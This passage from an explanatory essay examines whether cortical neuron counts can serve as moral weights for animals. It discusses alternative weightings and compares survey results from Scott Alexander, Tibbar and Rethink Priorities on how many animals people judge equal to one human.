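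A weight also needn't rise in proportion to neuron number. If it rose with the square root, a minke with a fifth as many cortical neurons as a human would have a weight of 0.45 to the human's 1, and four minkes would outweigh one human on every measure. Taking the square root doesn't change the order of the animals within a column, but it changes how many of one animal equal one of another, and policy decisions depend on that ratio.

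The evidence that people can be conscious without a cerebellum is a good reason to prefer the cortical column, but it doesn't show that the numbers in that column measure anything. One alternative gives equal weight to equal pain in any species. The philosopher Tatjana Višak has defended a version of this view, arguing that feelings signal to an animal how good or bad its situation is compared with its other options. On this view, a beetle's worst situation is as bad for the beetle as ours is for us. Shriver thinks any use of neuron counts should allow for the chance that this view is right. Even a 10% probability has a large effect. If we simply average the two views, it raises the raven's whole-brain weight from about 0.025 to 0.12.

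### Do people's judgments follow the counts?

If people's moral judgments closely matched neuron counts, that might be modest evidence in the counts' favour. In 2019, Scott Alexander asked his Tumblr followers how many of each of several animals equal one adult human in moral value. The medians of the 50 responses were very close to the ratios of cortical neurons. A reader called Tibbar then put the question to 263 people on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small tasks, and got much lower numbers.

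David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities ran a third survey, with 526 people from the same site, to find out why. The table shows the median number of animals that respondents considered equal to one human. The second column shows the ratio of a human's cortical neurons to the animal's.

| Animal | Neuron ratio | Alexander (50) | Tibbar (263) | Rethink Priorities (526) | Rethink Priorities, without "no number" answers |
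|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 40 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 75 |

Much of the difference between the first two surveys seems to come from people who think no number of, say, chickens could equal a human. Alexander told them they could leave the question blank or enter a very large number, while Tibbar gave no such instruction. Moss and Sleegers got medians close to Alexander's when they included these people and closer to Tibbar's when they left them out.

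Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Depending on the species, 14 to 33% said that one animal was equal to one human, and 18 to 32% said that no number of animals was. For chickens, the median was 1,000, but very few people gave an answer close to it. A fifth answered 7 or less, while more than a third answered at least 10,000 or said that no number would be enough.

All the sets of medians correlate strongly with cortical neuron counts, even though they differ tenfold or more for some animals. To find out why, Moss and Sleegers replaced the medians with ranks, numbering the animals from 1 to 6 in order of value, and the correlation stayed just as high. The correlation therefore shows little more than that people rank chimpanzees and elephants highest and chickens and lobsters lowest, which they could do without knowing anything about the animals' neuron counts.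 Some of the neuron figures are also rough. The ratio for cows comes from antelopes, and lobsters have no cortex.

The elephant is the only animal in the surveys that has more neurons than a human in its whole brain but fewer in its cortex. If moral worth followed whole-brain counts, one elephant would be worth three people, but no survey median puts an elephant above a human. That result fits cortical counts better, but it also fits a preference for our own species. None of the surveys included a whale, or any bird except the chicken. Moss and Sleegers suggest testing a wider range of animals and asking people how cute, dangerous or intelligent they find each one. Shriver argues that people would probably also rank chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimps for cuteness, yet nobody thinks cuteness measures moral weight.
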